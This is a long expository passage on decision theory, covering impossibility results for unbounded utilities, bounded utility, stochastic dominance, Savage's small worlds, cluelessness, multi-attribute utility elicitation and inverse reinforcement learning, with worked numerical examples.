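The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar result without assuming completeness or transitivity. Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, uses three axioms about an endless series of futures F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on:

- For every n, an even chance of Fₙ₊₁ or F₀ is better than Fₙ for certain (unbounded utilities).
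- If every part of one mixture is better than the matching part of another with the same probabilities, the whole mixture is better (dominance).
- No lottery is both better and worse than another (antisymmetry).

Futures with utilities of 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on satisfy the axiom of unbounded utilities. Consider the lottery

L = ½F₀ + ¼F₁ + ⅛F₂ + ….

We can also write it as

L = ½(½F₀ + ½F₁) + ¼(½F₀ + ½F₂) + ⅛(½F₀ + ½F₃) + ….

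Both lines give every future the same probability, so they describe the same lottery, L. By the axiom of unbounded utilities, ½F₀ + ½F₁ is better than F₀, ½F₀ + ½F₂ is better than F₁, and so on. Dominance then implies that the lottery on the second line is better than the one on the first. L is therefore better than itself, which contradicts antisymmetry. Riemann's theorem does not rule out treating the two lines as the same lottery, because the proof rearranges only probabilities, which have the same total in any order.

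If futures can also be arbitrarily bad, a weaker form of dominance is enough. It requires only that a mixture of lotteries all worse than F₀ is worse than F₀, and that a mixture of lotteries all better than F₀ is better. Suppose F₀ is worth 0, and a lottery gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on to futures worth 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on. If we pair each gain with the loss after it, every pair has a negative total, such as 1/2 − 3/4 = −1/4, so the lottery is a mixture of lotteries worse than F₀. If we instead set the first gain aside and pair each loss with the gain after it, every pair has a positive total, such as −3/4 + 9/8 = 3/8, so the same lottery is also a mixture of lotteries better than F₀. Christiano at first found it hard to think of a more basic axiom to give up than this form of dominance, though he later became more sympathetic to giving it up.

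### Why whole futures raise the problem

These problems rarely arise when modeling a shopper's choices, because shops have limited stock and an economist can set an upper limit on the goods in a basket without leaving out anything the shopper might buy. But a complete future includes how long humanity lasts and how many people ever live. Someone who thinks each additional good life matters as much as the last has a utility function with no upper limit.

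A commenter on Christiano's post suggests that physics may allow only finitely many futures, because a region of space can hold only a limited amount of data and the reachable universe won't last forever. If so, there would be a best future. But relying on this requires assigning zero probability to every theory of physics without such limits.

A person's own uncertainty about the future can have the same form as a St Petersburg lottery, so the problem can arise even though no casino could pay the prizes. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) considers an agent that gives some probability to every environment a computer program could simulate, as some theoretical AI systems do. More complicated programs can have lower probabilities, but each must stay above some lower limit that a computer could calculate. The agent's utility depends on everything it will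 ever perceive. For any number, however large, some finite series of perceptions guarantees more utility than that, and a program can find one. De Blanc proves that the expected utility of every policy is then infinite or undefined. If utility also has no lower limit, in the same sense, expected utility is always undefined.

The proof uses programs that print a number and stop. The largest number that such programs up to a given length can print grows faster with that length than any function a computer can calculate. Each of these programs can be built into another program that simulates an environment. This environment matches everything the agent has perceived so far, then gives it perceptions worth at least the printed number. The agent's probabilities for these environments stay above a limit that a computer can calculate, so they cannot always shrink as fast as the utilities grow, and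 infinitely many of the environments each add at least 1 to the expected utility. Gathering evidence doesn't help, because these environments fit whatever evidence the agent has.

De Blanc admits that letting utility depend only on perceptions is questionable, since people care about their friends and not just about seeming to have them. But *The trouble with unbounded utility functions* makes a similar argument about whole universes. Writing a number m takes about log₂ m binary digits, so if each extra digit halves a program's probability, including m in the program divides the probability by about m. Suppose the program simulates a universe with 2ᵐ happy lives. If m is 1,000, the probability falls by a factor of about 1,000, but there are about 10³⁰¹ lives. Larger values of m contribute even more, so the sum has no finite total.

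The other ways de Blanc lists to avoid this result are to consider fewer environments, to use a utility function that no computer can calculate, or to limit utility. De Blanc (2007) had proved for a simpler setting, in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, that a utility function a computer can calculate gives finite expected utilities only if it has a limit.

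### Putting a limit on utility

Savage's theory already limits utility, as Peter Fishburn proved in 1970. Savage's last postulate implies that if one act is at least as good as every consequence of a second act, it is at least as good as the second act. Let A be a St Petersburg ticket. Let H give the same prize as A if a separate coin lands heads, and nothing if it lands tails. A and H are each better than any single prize, so by this postulate they are equally good. But H is the same as A on heads and worse on tails, so another postulate makes A better, which is a contradiction. Savage's theory allows acts with every combination of consequences, so the only way to rule out tickets like A is to limit utility.

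An upper limit on utility need not change how anyone ranks futures that are certain to happen. For example, n billion good lives could have a utility of n/(n + 100), so 100 billion lives would have a utility of 0.5 and 1,000 billion about 0.91. Utility always rises with more lives but stays below 1.

The limit does affect gambles. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas consider a series of swaps that each make a prize much larger and slightly less likely. Suppose a woman can guarantee 10 billion good lives. Each swap multiplies the number of lives by 10 and the chance of getting them by 0.99, with no lives otherwise. If she always accepts, after 2,000 swaps she has about a one in 540 million chance of an enormous population. Beckstead and Thomas call it reckless to accept every swap.

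With the utility function above, she stops after three swaps, with a 97 percent chance of 10,000 billion lives. Those lives have a utility of 0.9901, and multiplying even the limit of 1 by 0.99 gives 0.99. So she would not accept another 1 percent cut in the probability for any number of lives. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. They show that anyone who is neither reckless nor timid must break transitivity. Timidity seems the easiest of the three to accept, at least if the limit is high enough that it affects only choices about vast populations.

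A limit on the utility of whole futures also makes people's choices depend on distant events. Suppose the woman can secure 100 billion good lives or take an even chance of 300 billion. The sure option has a utility of 0.5 and the gamble 0.375, so she takes the sure option. Now suppose another galaxy will contain 1,000 billion good lives whatever she does. The sure option then has a utility of about 0.9167 and the gamble about 0.9188, so she gambles. She therefore has to estimate how many people will live in the other galaxy before she can choose.

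Russell and Isaacs quote the philosopher Vann McGee's complaint that if utility has a limit, there must be some date so distant that a person should give up a thousand years of happiness starting then for a Snickers bar today. They also describe a Methuselah who would prefer any chance of a longer life, however small, to a dollar if it offered enough extra years. His preferences look reasonable, but they lead to St Petersburg lotteries and so to Lin's troubles. Russell and Isaacs say they don't know what to conclude, but they distrust intuitions about large numbers and cite an experiment in which people would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than to save 2,000.

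A limit on utility doesn't guarantee a best choice either. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that should eventually take a certain action but always does better by waiting one more step. This happens, for example, if acting on day n is worth 1 − 1/n and never acting is worth 0. To guarantee that a best policy exists, they require utility to be continuous, which in this example would make never acting worth 1.

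### Ranking fewer lotteries

Another option is to leave utility unlimited and not rank lotteries like St Petersburg. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, does this with a condition called truncation-continuity. The condition lets theories like Savage's cover any distribution with a finite average, including those with no upper or lower limit, such as the normal distribution. *Utility need not be bounded* also revises Savage's axioms to allow unlimited utility.

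This works only if the person's beliefs never amount to a St Petersburg lottery, and de Blanc's theorem shows that they easily can. Some commenters on Christiano's post suggest assigning probabilities that shrink faster than the prizes grow. That would keep expected values finite, but it would make the person's beliefs about the size of the universe depend on how much they would value a large one.

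One could also allow only finitely many outcomes for each decision. Christiano replies that if a child might one day face infinitely many different decisions, the parents' choices about how to raise the child already have infinitely many possible outcomes. He thinks people who insist on unlimited utility should perhaps stop using probabilities to describe uncertainty, which would leave Stuart Russell's definition with no lotteries to rank.

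### Using larger numbers

If there is only one positive infinity, a coin toss between an infinite reward and a gain of 10,000 has the same expected value as a toss between that reward and a loss of 10,000. Chen and Rubio (2020), in *Surreal Decisions*, use surreal numbers, a system devised by John Conway that includes infinitely large and infinitely small numbers. If the reward is worth ω, the tosses are worth ω/2 + 5,000 and ω/2 − 5,000, so the first is better. They also prove a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem in which probabilities can also be surreal numbers.

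But Chen and Rubio consider only finitely many possible states, which excludes the St Petersburg lottery. Lin's case shows why extending their approach to infinitely many states would fail. Every surreal number is either no greater than some ordinary number or greater than all of them. No surreal number can be the value of Lin's ticket, because the ticket is better than any value of the first kind but worse than any of the second.

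Infinite values are compatible with countable independence, however. Russell and Isaacs use a theorem from Jeffrey Russell's *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* (2020) to show that a complete and transitive ranking satisfies countable independence if and only if we can represent it by lists of numbers with fixed limits, compared in dictionary order. The lists can be endless, so a person could care infinitely more about today's happiness than tomorrow's, infinitely more about tomorrow's than the next day's, and so on forever. But they couldn't care infinitely more about each day than about the day before, because no day would come first in the list. The person who would avoid any chance of catastrophe fits this theory, but Methuselah does not, unless some finite lifespan is infinitely better than a dollar to him.

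### Ranking by stochastic dominance

One lottery stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. An even chance of $10 dominates an even chance of $5. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019) explores a theory that requires people only to reject dominated options. Under this theory, Lin's two unopened tickets are equally good. If she learns that A has won $16, the theory doesn't require her to swap it for B, because B has only a 1 in 8 chance of winning at least that much.

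The rule looks far too weak because it doesn't require someone to prefer a 99 percent chance of a million dollars to one dollar for certain. Tarsney replies that people who care about the total value of the world are very uncertain about how much value exists apart from their own choice. This uncertainty makes dominance much more common.

Suppose a woman can add 1 unit of value for certain or take an even chance of adding 3. For any target for the world's total value, only the gamble reaches it if the rest of the world falls short by between 1 and 3 units and she wins, while only the certain unit reaches it if the shortfall is at most 1 unit and she would have lost the gamble. Winning and losing are equally likely, but the gamble helps over a range twice as wide. If her uncertainty about the rest of the world covers hundreds of units and tails off gradually, the shortfall is more likely to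 fall in the wider range whatever the target, so the gamble has the better chance of reaching every target and therefore dominates.

Now suppose the gamble is a one in a million chance of adding 10 million units, which has an expected value of 10. If her uncertainty covers about 10,000 units, the certain unit raises her chance of reaching some target by about one in 10,000. The gamble can't raise her chance of reaching any target by more than one in a million, so it doesn't dominate the certain unit, and she may refuse it. Tarsney's theory agrees with many ordinary judgements about risk without requiring her to take long shots, but it leaves many pairs of lotteries unranked. What she may choose also depends on her uncertainty about distant parts of the world, much as it does when utility has a limit.

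Treating lotteries as equally good whenever they offer the same prizes with the same probabilities creates a further difficulty. Let Y be a St Petersburg ticket. Let X pay $2 if a separate coin lands heads and twice Y's prize if it lands tails, and let Z do the reverse. All three offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, but X and Z together always pay exactly $2 more than two copies of Y. Someone who would exchange any ticket for an equally good one, whatever else she held, would give up X and Z for two copies of Y and lose $2 for certain. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, prove that a coherent system of prices cannot treat all such tickets alike. A person who ranks complete futures can avoid the loss by comparing everything she would own after each trade, instead of comparing single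 tickets.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Tarsney cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that the future could contain 10⁵² human lives. Even if this estimate has only a 1 percent chance of being right, reducing the risk of extinction by 10⁻²⁰ is worth 10³⁰ lives on average. Many people would refuse to base a decision on so small a probability, and the simplest way to avoid doing so is to ignore every probability below some threshold.

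Suppose a man ignores chances below one in 1,000. He would refuse to take a one in 500 risk of death for $10. Now suppose the offer takes effect only if two coins both land heads. The risk is then one in 2,000, so he ignores it and accepts. If both coins land heads, he will wish he had refused. His choices violate independence even though there are only a few possible outcomes, and Christiano finds this less appealing than limiting utility.

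Complete futures make the threshold even harder to apply. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely futures, each has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and the man would have to ignore them all. He could apply the threshold to groups of futures instead, but then his choices would depend on how he grouped them. For example, a one in 500 risk of death is above his threshold, but it is made up entirely of risks below the threshold, such as the risk of dying on a particular street in a particular minute.

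## Getting from whole futures back to everyday choices

Few everyday choices involve endless futures or unlimited prizes. On the morning of a job interview, a woman at a hotel breakfast has to choose between coffee and tea. A ranking of probability distributions over complete futures covers this choice, but people don't compare such distributions when they order a drink. She needs a simpler way to choose based on what she cares about, and the simplest is to ask which drink she likes better.

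### Liking coffee and choosing tea

Suppose that only the drink and the interview matter to her this morning, and that the four possible futures have these utilities for her:

| Drink | Interview goes well | Interview goes badly |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 100 | 41 |
| Tea | 99 | 40 |

Coffee is worth 1 more than tea to her however the interview goes. Philosophers call this a *ceteris paribus* preference, one that holds other things being equal. On Georg Henrik von Wright's account in *The Logic of Preference* (1963), she has this preference, roughly, if she prefers the coffee future in every pair of futures that differ only in the drink.

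However, coffee makes her hands shake. The interview goes well with probability 0.90 after coffee and 0.93 after tea, so the expected utilities are

coffee: 0.90 × 100 + 0.10 × 41 = 94.10

tea: 0.93 × 99 + 0.07 × 40 = 94.87.

Overall, she prefers tea. A good interview is worth 59 to her and the nicer drink is worth 1, so tea is the better choice whenever it raises her chance of a good interview by more than 1/59, or about 1.7 percentage points.

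This seems to break a rule that Savage, in the 1972 edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*, called the sure-thing principle. In his example, a businessman is considering buying some property before a presidential election. He would buy it if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy it without waiting for the result. Likewise, the woman would choose coffee if she knew the interview would go well, and also if she knew it would go badly. But her choice affects how the interview goes, unlike the businessman's purchase, which doesn't affect the election.

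Savage's states describe only what is outside a person's control. We could divide her morning into three such states: the interview goes well whatever she drinks (probability 0.90), goes well only if she drinks tea (0.03), or goes badly whatever she drinks (0.07). In the second state, coffee gives her 41 and tea gives her 99. Coffee is therefore not better in every state, so the principle does not recommend it.

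A person can also have an all-told preference without an other-things-equal one. Someone who likes soup on cold days and ice cream on hot days does not prefer the same one in every pair of otherwise identical futures. But if tomorrow will probably be cold, they may prefer, all told, to buy soup.

"Other things equal" is hard to define. In a 1996 article, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed deriving such preferences from a ranking of complete alternatives by comparing alternatives that are as similar as possible apart from the matter in question. But someone has to judge which similarities count. If we hold the caffeine in the woman's blood fixed, the coffee must be decaffeinated, and she may not prefer it to tea.

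Both kinds of preference follow from a ranking of complete futures. Other-things-equal preferences require only comparisons between pairs of futures, while all-told preferences also require probabilities. Her all-told preferences should guide her order.

### One decision for a whole life

The calculation stopped at the interview, but the interview may lead to a job, a new city and a different circle of friends. Savage wrote that to leave nothing out, a person would have to imagine every possible policy for the rest of their life in minute detail, consider how each would turn out in every possible state of the world, and choose one now. He called this "utterly ridiculous" because the task is so far beyond human powers that people cannot even plan a picnic that way.

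Yet Savage also wrote that this idealisation had guided his whole argument. In principle, a person makes only one decision, how to live, but in practice they divide it into simplified problems, which he called small worlds. The theory can be realistic only if some of these problems work like smaller versions of the whole decision.

Savage's example is a man named Jones, who can spend $1,000 on a sedan, spend it on a convertible or keep it. The simplest analysis treats these as three definite enjoyments, but each is a gamble on later events. The convertible is fragile, and makes up for that only if Jones gets the long holiday he hopes for in a warm and scenic place. If someone in his family falls ill, he will wish he had kept the money. If prices rise sharply, he will be glad to have bought almost anything durable. Savage therefore defined a consequence in a small world as an act in the grand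 world. The small-world utility of "the convertible" is the average utility of everything that owning it might lead to.

### The bicycle that is worth less when it rains

An average of this kind can mislead when the event that decides whether someone gets a prize also affects what the prize is worth. Suppose a bicycle is worth 10 to a woman if the coming year is dry and 2 if it is wet, and she thinks the two are equally likely. In a small world that describes the prize only as "the bicycle", its utility is the average, 6. A sum of cash is worth 5 to her in any weather, so she rightly prefers the bicycle.

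Now suppose she will receive her prize only if the year is wet.

| Prize, received only if the year is wet | Value using the small world's utilities | Value in the larger world |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 |
| Cash | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 |

The small world recommends the bicycle, and the larger world recommends the cash. Savage found the condition that rules out such errors. For any two prizes x and y in the small world, and any small-world event B with a positive probability,

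E(x − y | B) = E(x − y),

where E is the average utility in the grand world. In other words, learning that B has happened must not change how much better one prize is than the other. The bicycle is better than the cash by 1 on average, but it is better by 5 if the year is dry and worse by 3 if it is wet.

In this case she could notice the error, because Savage's postulates don't allow her preference between two consequences to reverse when she learns about the weather. Savage discussed a similar reversal, where someone must buy either a bathing suit or a tennis racket before finding out where a picnic will be. He answered that the real consequences are experiences, not the ownership of a racket. They include swimming with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while everyone else swims. By the same reasoning, the woman should replace "the bicycle" with a year of dry rides,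 worth 10, and a year of wet ones, worth 2.

Other small worlds satisfy every postulate and still fail Savage's condition. Suppose the only prizes are the bicycle, a half share in it that is worth half as much in either weather, and nothing. The woman prefers the whole bicycle to the half share in both wet and dry years, so her preference doesn't reverse. Given a choice between the bicycle in a wet year, worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the half share in a dry year, worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, she takes the half share. An observer who values the prizes at their averages of 6 and 3 can explain all her choices by assuming that she gives a wet year a probability of one-sixth, when her real probability is one-half. With the observer's numbers, the two options are still worth 6 × 1/6 = 1 and 3 × 5/6 = 2.5.

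Savage called small worlds of this sort pseudo-microcosms. To his surprise, he proved that their utilities are always correct and only their probabilities can be wrong. Aumann found this problem in the husband's bets on his wife's survival. The observer will correctly predict every choice among these three prizes, but will predict wrongly when someone offers cash.

Savage thought people were unlikely to mistake a pseudo-microcosm for a real microcosm, but he admitted he had no practical test for one, because checking the condition seems to require taking the grand world "much too seriously". He was most confident about lotteries in which someone draws numbered tickets from a drum. For an ordinary person, the number drawn affects life only through the prizes, so a bicycle is worth the same whichever number comes up.

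### Leaving out the rest of life

Savage's condition makes sure that a small world values its prizes correctly. A further worry is about matters that a person has left out altogether. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, give two conditions that together guarantee that the best choice in a small world is also part of the best plan in the large one. Let a be the utility of the part of life the person considers and b the utility of everything else. The total utility must have the form

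a + b + kab,

where k is a constant and both 1 + ka and 1 + kb are always positive. The person's beliefs about the two parts must also be independent, so that learning about one would tell them nothing about the other. If k is 0, the utilities simply add up and independence is unnecessary.

Suppose a woman can take a safe job worth 3 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 8 or 0. She considers only the jobs and chooses the risky one because its average is 4. The rest of her life is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0, and k is 0.1. If the job's worth is independent of the rest of her life, the risky job gives an average total of 4 + 5 + 0.1 × 4 × 5 = 11 and the safe one gives 3 + 5 + 0.1 × 3 × 5 = 9.5, so she was right. But suppose the risky employer does well only in recessions, which ruin her husband's business. The risky job is then worth 8 only when the rest of her life is worth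 0, so the last term is 0 and the average total is 4 + 5 = 9. The safe job still gives 9.5, so she should have taken it.

The form of the utility function can also make choices depend on distant events. Someone whose utility for n billion lives is n/(n + 100) may have to know the population of a distant galaxy before choosing a gamble, because that function doesn't fit Grant and Quiggin's formula. They give an example about money that does fit. Applied to lives, the same function is 1 − e^(−n/100), which also has an upper limit of 1. A person with this function prefers 100 billion lives for certain (utility 0.63) to an even chance of 300 billion (0.48), however many people live in the other galaxy, because the extra lives shrink every difference in utility in the same proportion. A limit on utility therefore need not make choices depend on distant events. However, this person's willingness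 to take a gamble never changes with what they already have, whereas most people will risk $1,000 more readily when they are rich.

### How far to trust a small world

Binmore argues in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017) that Savage's theory applies only to small worlds, and that economists who use it everywhere have forgotten this. *Making decisions in large worlds* defines a small world as one where it is always feasible to consider the possible consequences of a choice before making it.

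In Binmore's account, a person who looks before they leap asks, for each possible course of events, what probabilities their gut feeling would suggest if they had lived through it. The answers will probably be inconsistent, so the person adjusts them until they fit together, much as Savage revised his answers to Allais. The person has a single set of starting probabilities only after this adjustment. Updating those probabilities on new evidence then takes no further judgment, since the person has already decided what to believe in each case. This whole process is impossible for a large world, because nobody can list in advance everything they might learn.

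If Binmore is right, a person could have a good ranking of complete futures and still lack the probabilities needed to use it in choosing a career. Binmore follows Savage only in part. Savage agreed that nobody could carry out the grand decision, but he still used it to define what makes a small world satisfactory.

Joyce's view is closer to that second idea. A person should treat a small-world preference as an estimate of the preference they would have after considering everything relevant, and the preference is sound if they would keep it as they refined the description. The woman would not keep her preference for a bicycle in a wet year once she separated wet rides from dry ones. According to the encyclopedia article *Savage, Leonard James*, Joyce replaced Savage's constant acts with the requirement that a person's preferences can be extended coherently, which allows brief small-world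 descriptions to be used in place of complete ones.

*Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives an example of why this can work. Building sites, ambulances and places to stop for petrol could all affect someone's drive to work, but a driver with a good estimate of how long each route takes doesn't need to think about any of them.

This fits Russell's definition well, because complete futures can then serve as the standard for a correct choice without anyone having to list them. But people can't check whether a refinement they haven't thought of would change their preference. Adding the interview changed the woman's choice from coffee to tea. If she then considered that the job might make her miserable, she might no longer want the interview to go well and might go back to coffee. However many details she considers, she generally can't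 be sure that another won't change her choice again.

Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, doubts that there is a finished ranking for a small world to approximate. He thinks people construct their probabilities and preferences as well as their small worlds. In his view, an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy that compares someone's problem with a gambler's in a pure game of chance. The analogy is excellent for tickets drawn from a drum but much weaker for choosing a career, where a different kind of argument may be more convincing. Shafer also argues that Savage's case for his postulates relies on assumptions about people that experiments have refuted.

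If Shafer is right, Joyce's test may have no unique answer. Two people could start with the same vague concerns, refine their descriptions with equal care but in different orders, and end up with different preferences. Neither would be mistaken, because no ranking would have existed beforehand for them to get wrong.

### Possibilities that nobody considered

Some refinements are missing because the person has never thought of them. Dekel and colleagues distinguish this from giving an event a probability of zero. Someone who has considered a revolution and ruled it out learns nothing from hearing that there might or might not be one, but the same remark could change the decision of someone who had never thought of it.

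One example is a person who can buy an umbrella, save the money or invest it in Haiti, and who has considered whether it might rain but not whether there might be a revolution.

| Option | Rain and a revolution | Rain only | A revolution only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Save the money | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Invest in Haiti | −100 | 10 | −100 | 10 |

If the probability of rain is one-half, the umbrella is worth 5.5 and saving is worth 4. The person's small world has only two states, rain and no rain, and neither determines what investing is worth. In one approach that Dekel and colleagues survey, the person takes for granted that there will be no revolution. Investing then seems to be worth 10 and clearly best. Once the person considers a revolution and gives it probability r, investing is worth 10 − 110r, which is more than the umbrella is worth only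 if r is below about 4 percent.

Another approach assumes the person knows that something may be missing, so investing leads to a set of possible results, −100 or 10, without probabilities. This could help explain why people sometimes prefer short contracts to long ones. They expect to overlook more about the distant future, even though they can't say what.

Dietrich (2016), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, asks how a ranking should change when new possibilities come into view. He imagines a planner who is deciding where to build a nuclear power plant on an island and has never considered a tsunami. Dietrich extends Savage's axioms to cover changes like this, and derives three rules:

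- The probabilities of events that the planner already recognised keep their proportions. If he gave calm weather 0.8 and a storm 0.2, and now gives a tsunami 0.1, the other two become 0.72 and 0.18.
- The utilities of outcomes he already recognised may move to a new scale, but the ratios of the gaps between them stay the same. If cheap power, expensive power and shortages were worth 10, 6 and 0, they could become 100, 98 and 95 on a scale where a radiation leak is worth 0.
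- Some probabilities never change. Dietrich interprets these as objective risks.

The second rule covers only outcomes that the planner still describes the same way. If he realises that "cheap power" could come with or without a poisoned fishery, he has to value the two separately, and he can't work out those values from his old number for cheap power.

Binmore would reject the first rule as a general requirement. He argues that when a surprise reveals something a person had never properly examined, they should think again, and may reasonably reverse their view of which of two familiar events is more likely. Dietrich's rule is plausible when a surprise only adds a possibility to a list the person had thought through, but less so when it shows that they had misunderstood how the world works, as the financial crisis of 2007–2008 did for many people.

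Binmore also doubts that a person can give a new possibility a precise probability straight away. Suppose the planner realises that a storm could flood the site, and is sure that nothing else could. His old beliefs imply only that the probability of a flood is between 0 and 0.2, the probability of a storm. Binmore proposes using an average of these two limits to value a bet on the flood. The ordinary average, with equal weights, is 0.1. Binmore finds a geometric mean more attractive, but here it would be 0 (the square root of 0 × 0.2). The planner would then pay nothing for insurance that paid out only after a flood, which seems a poor response to discovering a danger.

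### Effects that nobody can foresee

Even someone who has thought of every kind of event may have no idea what their acts will lead to in the long run. In a 2000 article, the philosopher James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares the life of a pregnant woman, a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Small acts can matter as much. If the woman at breakfast waits an extra minute for her tea, she delays a stranger in the lift, the stranger and their partner conceive a different child that night, and in a few centuries much of the population may consist of different people. The 0.77 by which tea beat coffee is tiny compared with an effect of that size.

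In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves argued that such cases are less worrying than they look. The woman has no more reason to think that tea will lead to a future tyrant than that coffee will. If the two drinks are equally likely to have each distant effect, the effects cancel out in the expected utilities, however large they are, and tea is still better by 0.77. Greaves called this simple cluelessness.

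Complex cluelessness is harder to deal with. Here a person has reasons to expect large effects in both directions and doesn't know how to weigh them. One of Greaves's examples is donating to prevent malaria. The donation saves children's lives, but it may also affect the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments both that this would be good and that it would be bad.

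Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lives saved are worth 100 and the later effects are worth either 500 or −300. If the good effects have probability p, the donation is worth

100 + 500p − 300(1 − p) = 800p − 200,

so it does more good than harm on average only if p is above one-quarter. A donor who can say no more than that p is between 0.1 and 0.6 gets a value anywhere from −120 to 280. If we represent the donor's beliefs by that whole range of probabilities, and require a preference to hold for all of them, the donor neither prefers to give nor prefers to keep the money.

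This resembles the case of the woman who could not rank the quiet civilisation against the restless one, but the donor's gap has a different source. Shown films of the two long-run futures, the donor might say at once which is better, but cannot say how likely a donation is to lead to each. A complete ranking of futures would not supply those probabilities. Someone who cared only about the next fifty years could ignore most of the uncertain effects, but a person whose ranking gives every later generation full weight can't. That person may find that the ranking settles the choice between coffee and tea but not whether to give to charity.

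## Learning a person's ranking from answers and behaviour

An adviser who wants to help a donor choose between charities has to learn which futures the donor prefers, and by how much. Suppose the adviser describes futures with only twenty yes-or-no features, such as whether the donor has grandchildren or whether a certain forest survives. That makes 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 kinds of future. Giving two of them utilities of 0 and 1 fixes the scale, which leaves 1,048,574 utilities to learn. At ten questions for each utility and one question a minute, day and night, the interview would last about twenty years.

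If the features contribute independently, the utility of a future is just the sum of a weight for each feature it has:

u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀,

where xᵢ is 1 if the future has feature i and 0 if it doesn't. Only the ratios between the weights matter, so 19 numbers are enough, and the interview takes about three hours.

### When features can be learned separately

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the conditions that justify such shortcuts in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). The simple sum requires additive independence, meaning a person's preferences between lotteries depend only on the chance of each feature, not on which features occur together.

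A choice between two coin flips can test additive independence. Suppose a woman might live in Lisbon and might learn Portuguese. With the first coin, heads gives her both and tails gives her neither. With the second, heads gives her only Lisbon and tails gives her only Portuguese. Both coins give her a one-half chance of each, so additive independence requires her to be indifferent between them. But if having both is worth 10 to her, Lisbon alone 5, Portuguese alone 1 and neither 0, the first coin averages 5 and the second 3. She therefore prefers the first, and adding a value for Lisbon to a value for Portuguese cannot represent her preferences.

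A weaker condition, utility independence, requires that her ranking of lotteries over some of the features stay the same whatever the other features are. She finds Lisbon alone as good as a 50 percent chance of having both and a 50 percent chance of having neither. The adviser can ask her again, this time assuming that the forest has died. If her answer is no longer 50 percent, the condition fails. If every group of features passes, her utility function is either a simple sum or has the form

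1 + Ku = (1 + Kw₁x₁)(1 + Kw₂x₂) … (1 + Kw₂₀x₂₀).

For two features, this is the formula a + b + kab that Grant and Quiggin used to separate one part of life from the rest. Lisbon and Portuguese fit it with K = 0.8, because 5 + 1 + 0.8 × 5 × 1 = 10. One pair is little evidence for the formula, since some K would fit almost any pair. The formula also requires the same K to fit every pair, which is harder to satisfy.

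Generalised additive models make weaker assumptions. They group features that interact, give each group its own table of values, and add up the values from the tables. The groups can overlap. Lisbon and Portuguese would share a table, while the forest could have its own.

| Assumption about the twenty features | Numbers to find |
|---|---|
| None | 1,048,574 |
| Any two may interact, but no larger group does | 209 |
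| Each interacts only with the next one on the list | 38 |
| Every group is utility independent of the rest | 20 |
| Additive independence | 19 |

Conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, which Craig Boutilier and colleagues introduced in 1999, represent preferences without numbers. For each feature, the person says which other features affect their preference about it, and then which option they prefer in each case, other things being equal. A man might prefer the country to the city, a car if he lives in the country, no car if he lives in the city, and a dog in any case. If no feature depends on more than two others, twenty features with two options each take at most 80 answers about which option is preferred. One future ranks above another if a series of single changes, each for the better, leads from the second to the first. The man's answers don't settle whether he would rather live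 in the country without a dog or in the city with one, although he may know. They also don't settle most choices between lotteries.

Nobody can test these conditions completely. Twenty yes-or-no features form 190 pairs, and for each pair the other eighteen features have 262,144 possible combinations, so a full test of additive independence would involve almost 50 million pairs of coins. An adviser has to guess which features interact and test those. The guess is riskier for whole futures than for goods, because much of what people care about depends on how events combine. For example, a promise can change what it means to read a diary.

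### Working backwards from behaviour

An observer could instead learn from what people do. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, looks for a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour. The observer needs a record of what the person did in each situation, knowledge of where each act leads, and a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the person turns goals into acts. In the most common model, a person chooses an act with a probability proportional to e^(Q/σ), where Q is the value of the act and everything it leads to, and σ measures how random the choices are. If σ is 1, a person choosing between two acts whose values differ by 1 takes the better one about 73 percent of the time. So if a man drives to work by the coast road on 73 mornings out of 100 and by the motorway on the rest, the observer concludes that the coast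 road is worth about 1 more to him.

Economists arrived at the same formula independently, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026). They use it to predict how people would respond to untried policies, such as a lower tax on new cars in Denmark. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

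The two fields interpret the formula differently. Economists assume the man always takes the road that is best for him, and seems erratic only because the observer can't see all his reasons, such as a friend who needed a lift. AI researchers more often attribute the variation to the way he chooses. The same record fits both interpretations, so an observer can't tell from it whether the 27 mornings on the motorway were mistakes.

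Even with the right behavioural model, many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Suppose a woman takes a bus to the market and walks from there to her office, although she could cycle, which is worth −2 to her. The bus may be worth −1 and the walk 0. Or the bus may be worth −6 and the walk 5, because she enjoys walking through the market. Either way, the journey by bus and on foot is worth −1, so she prefers it to cycling. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that, in general, behaviour determines rewards only up to adjustments of this kind, which attach an arbitrary number to each situation.

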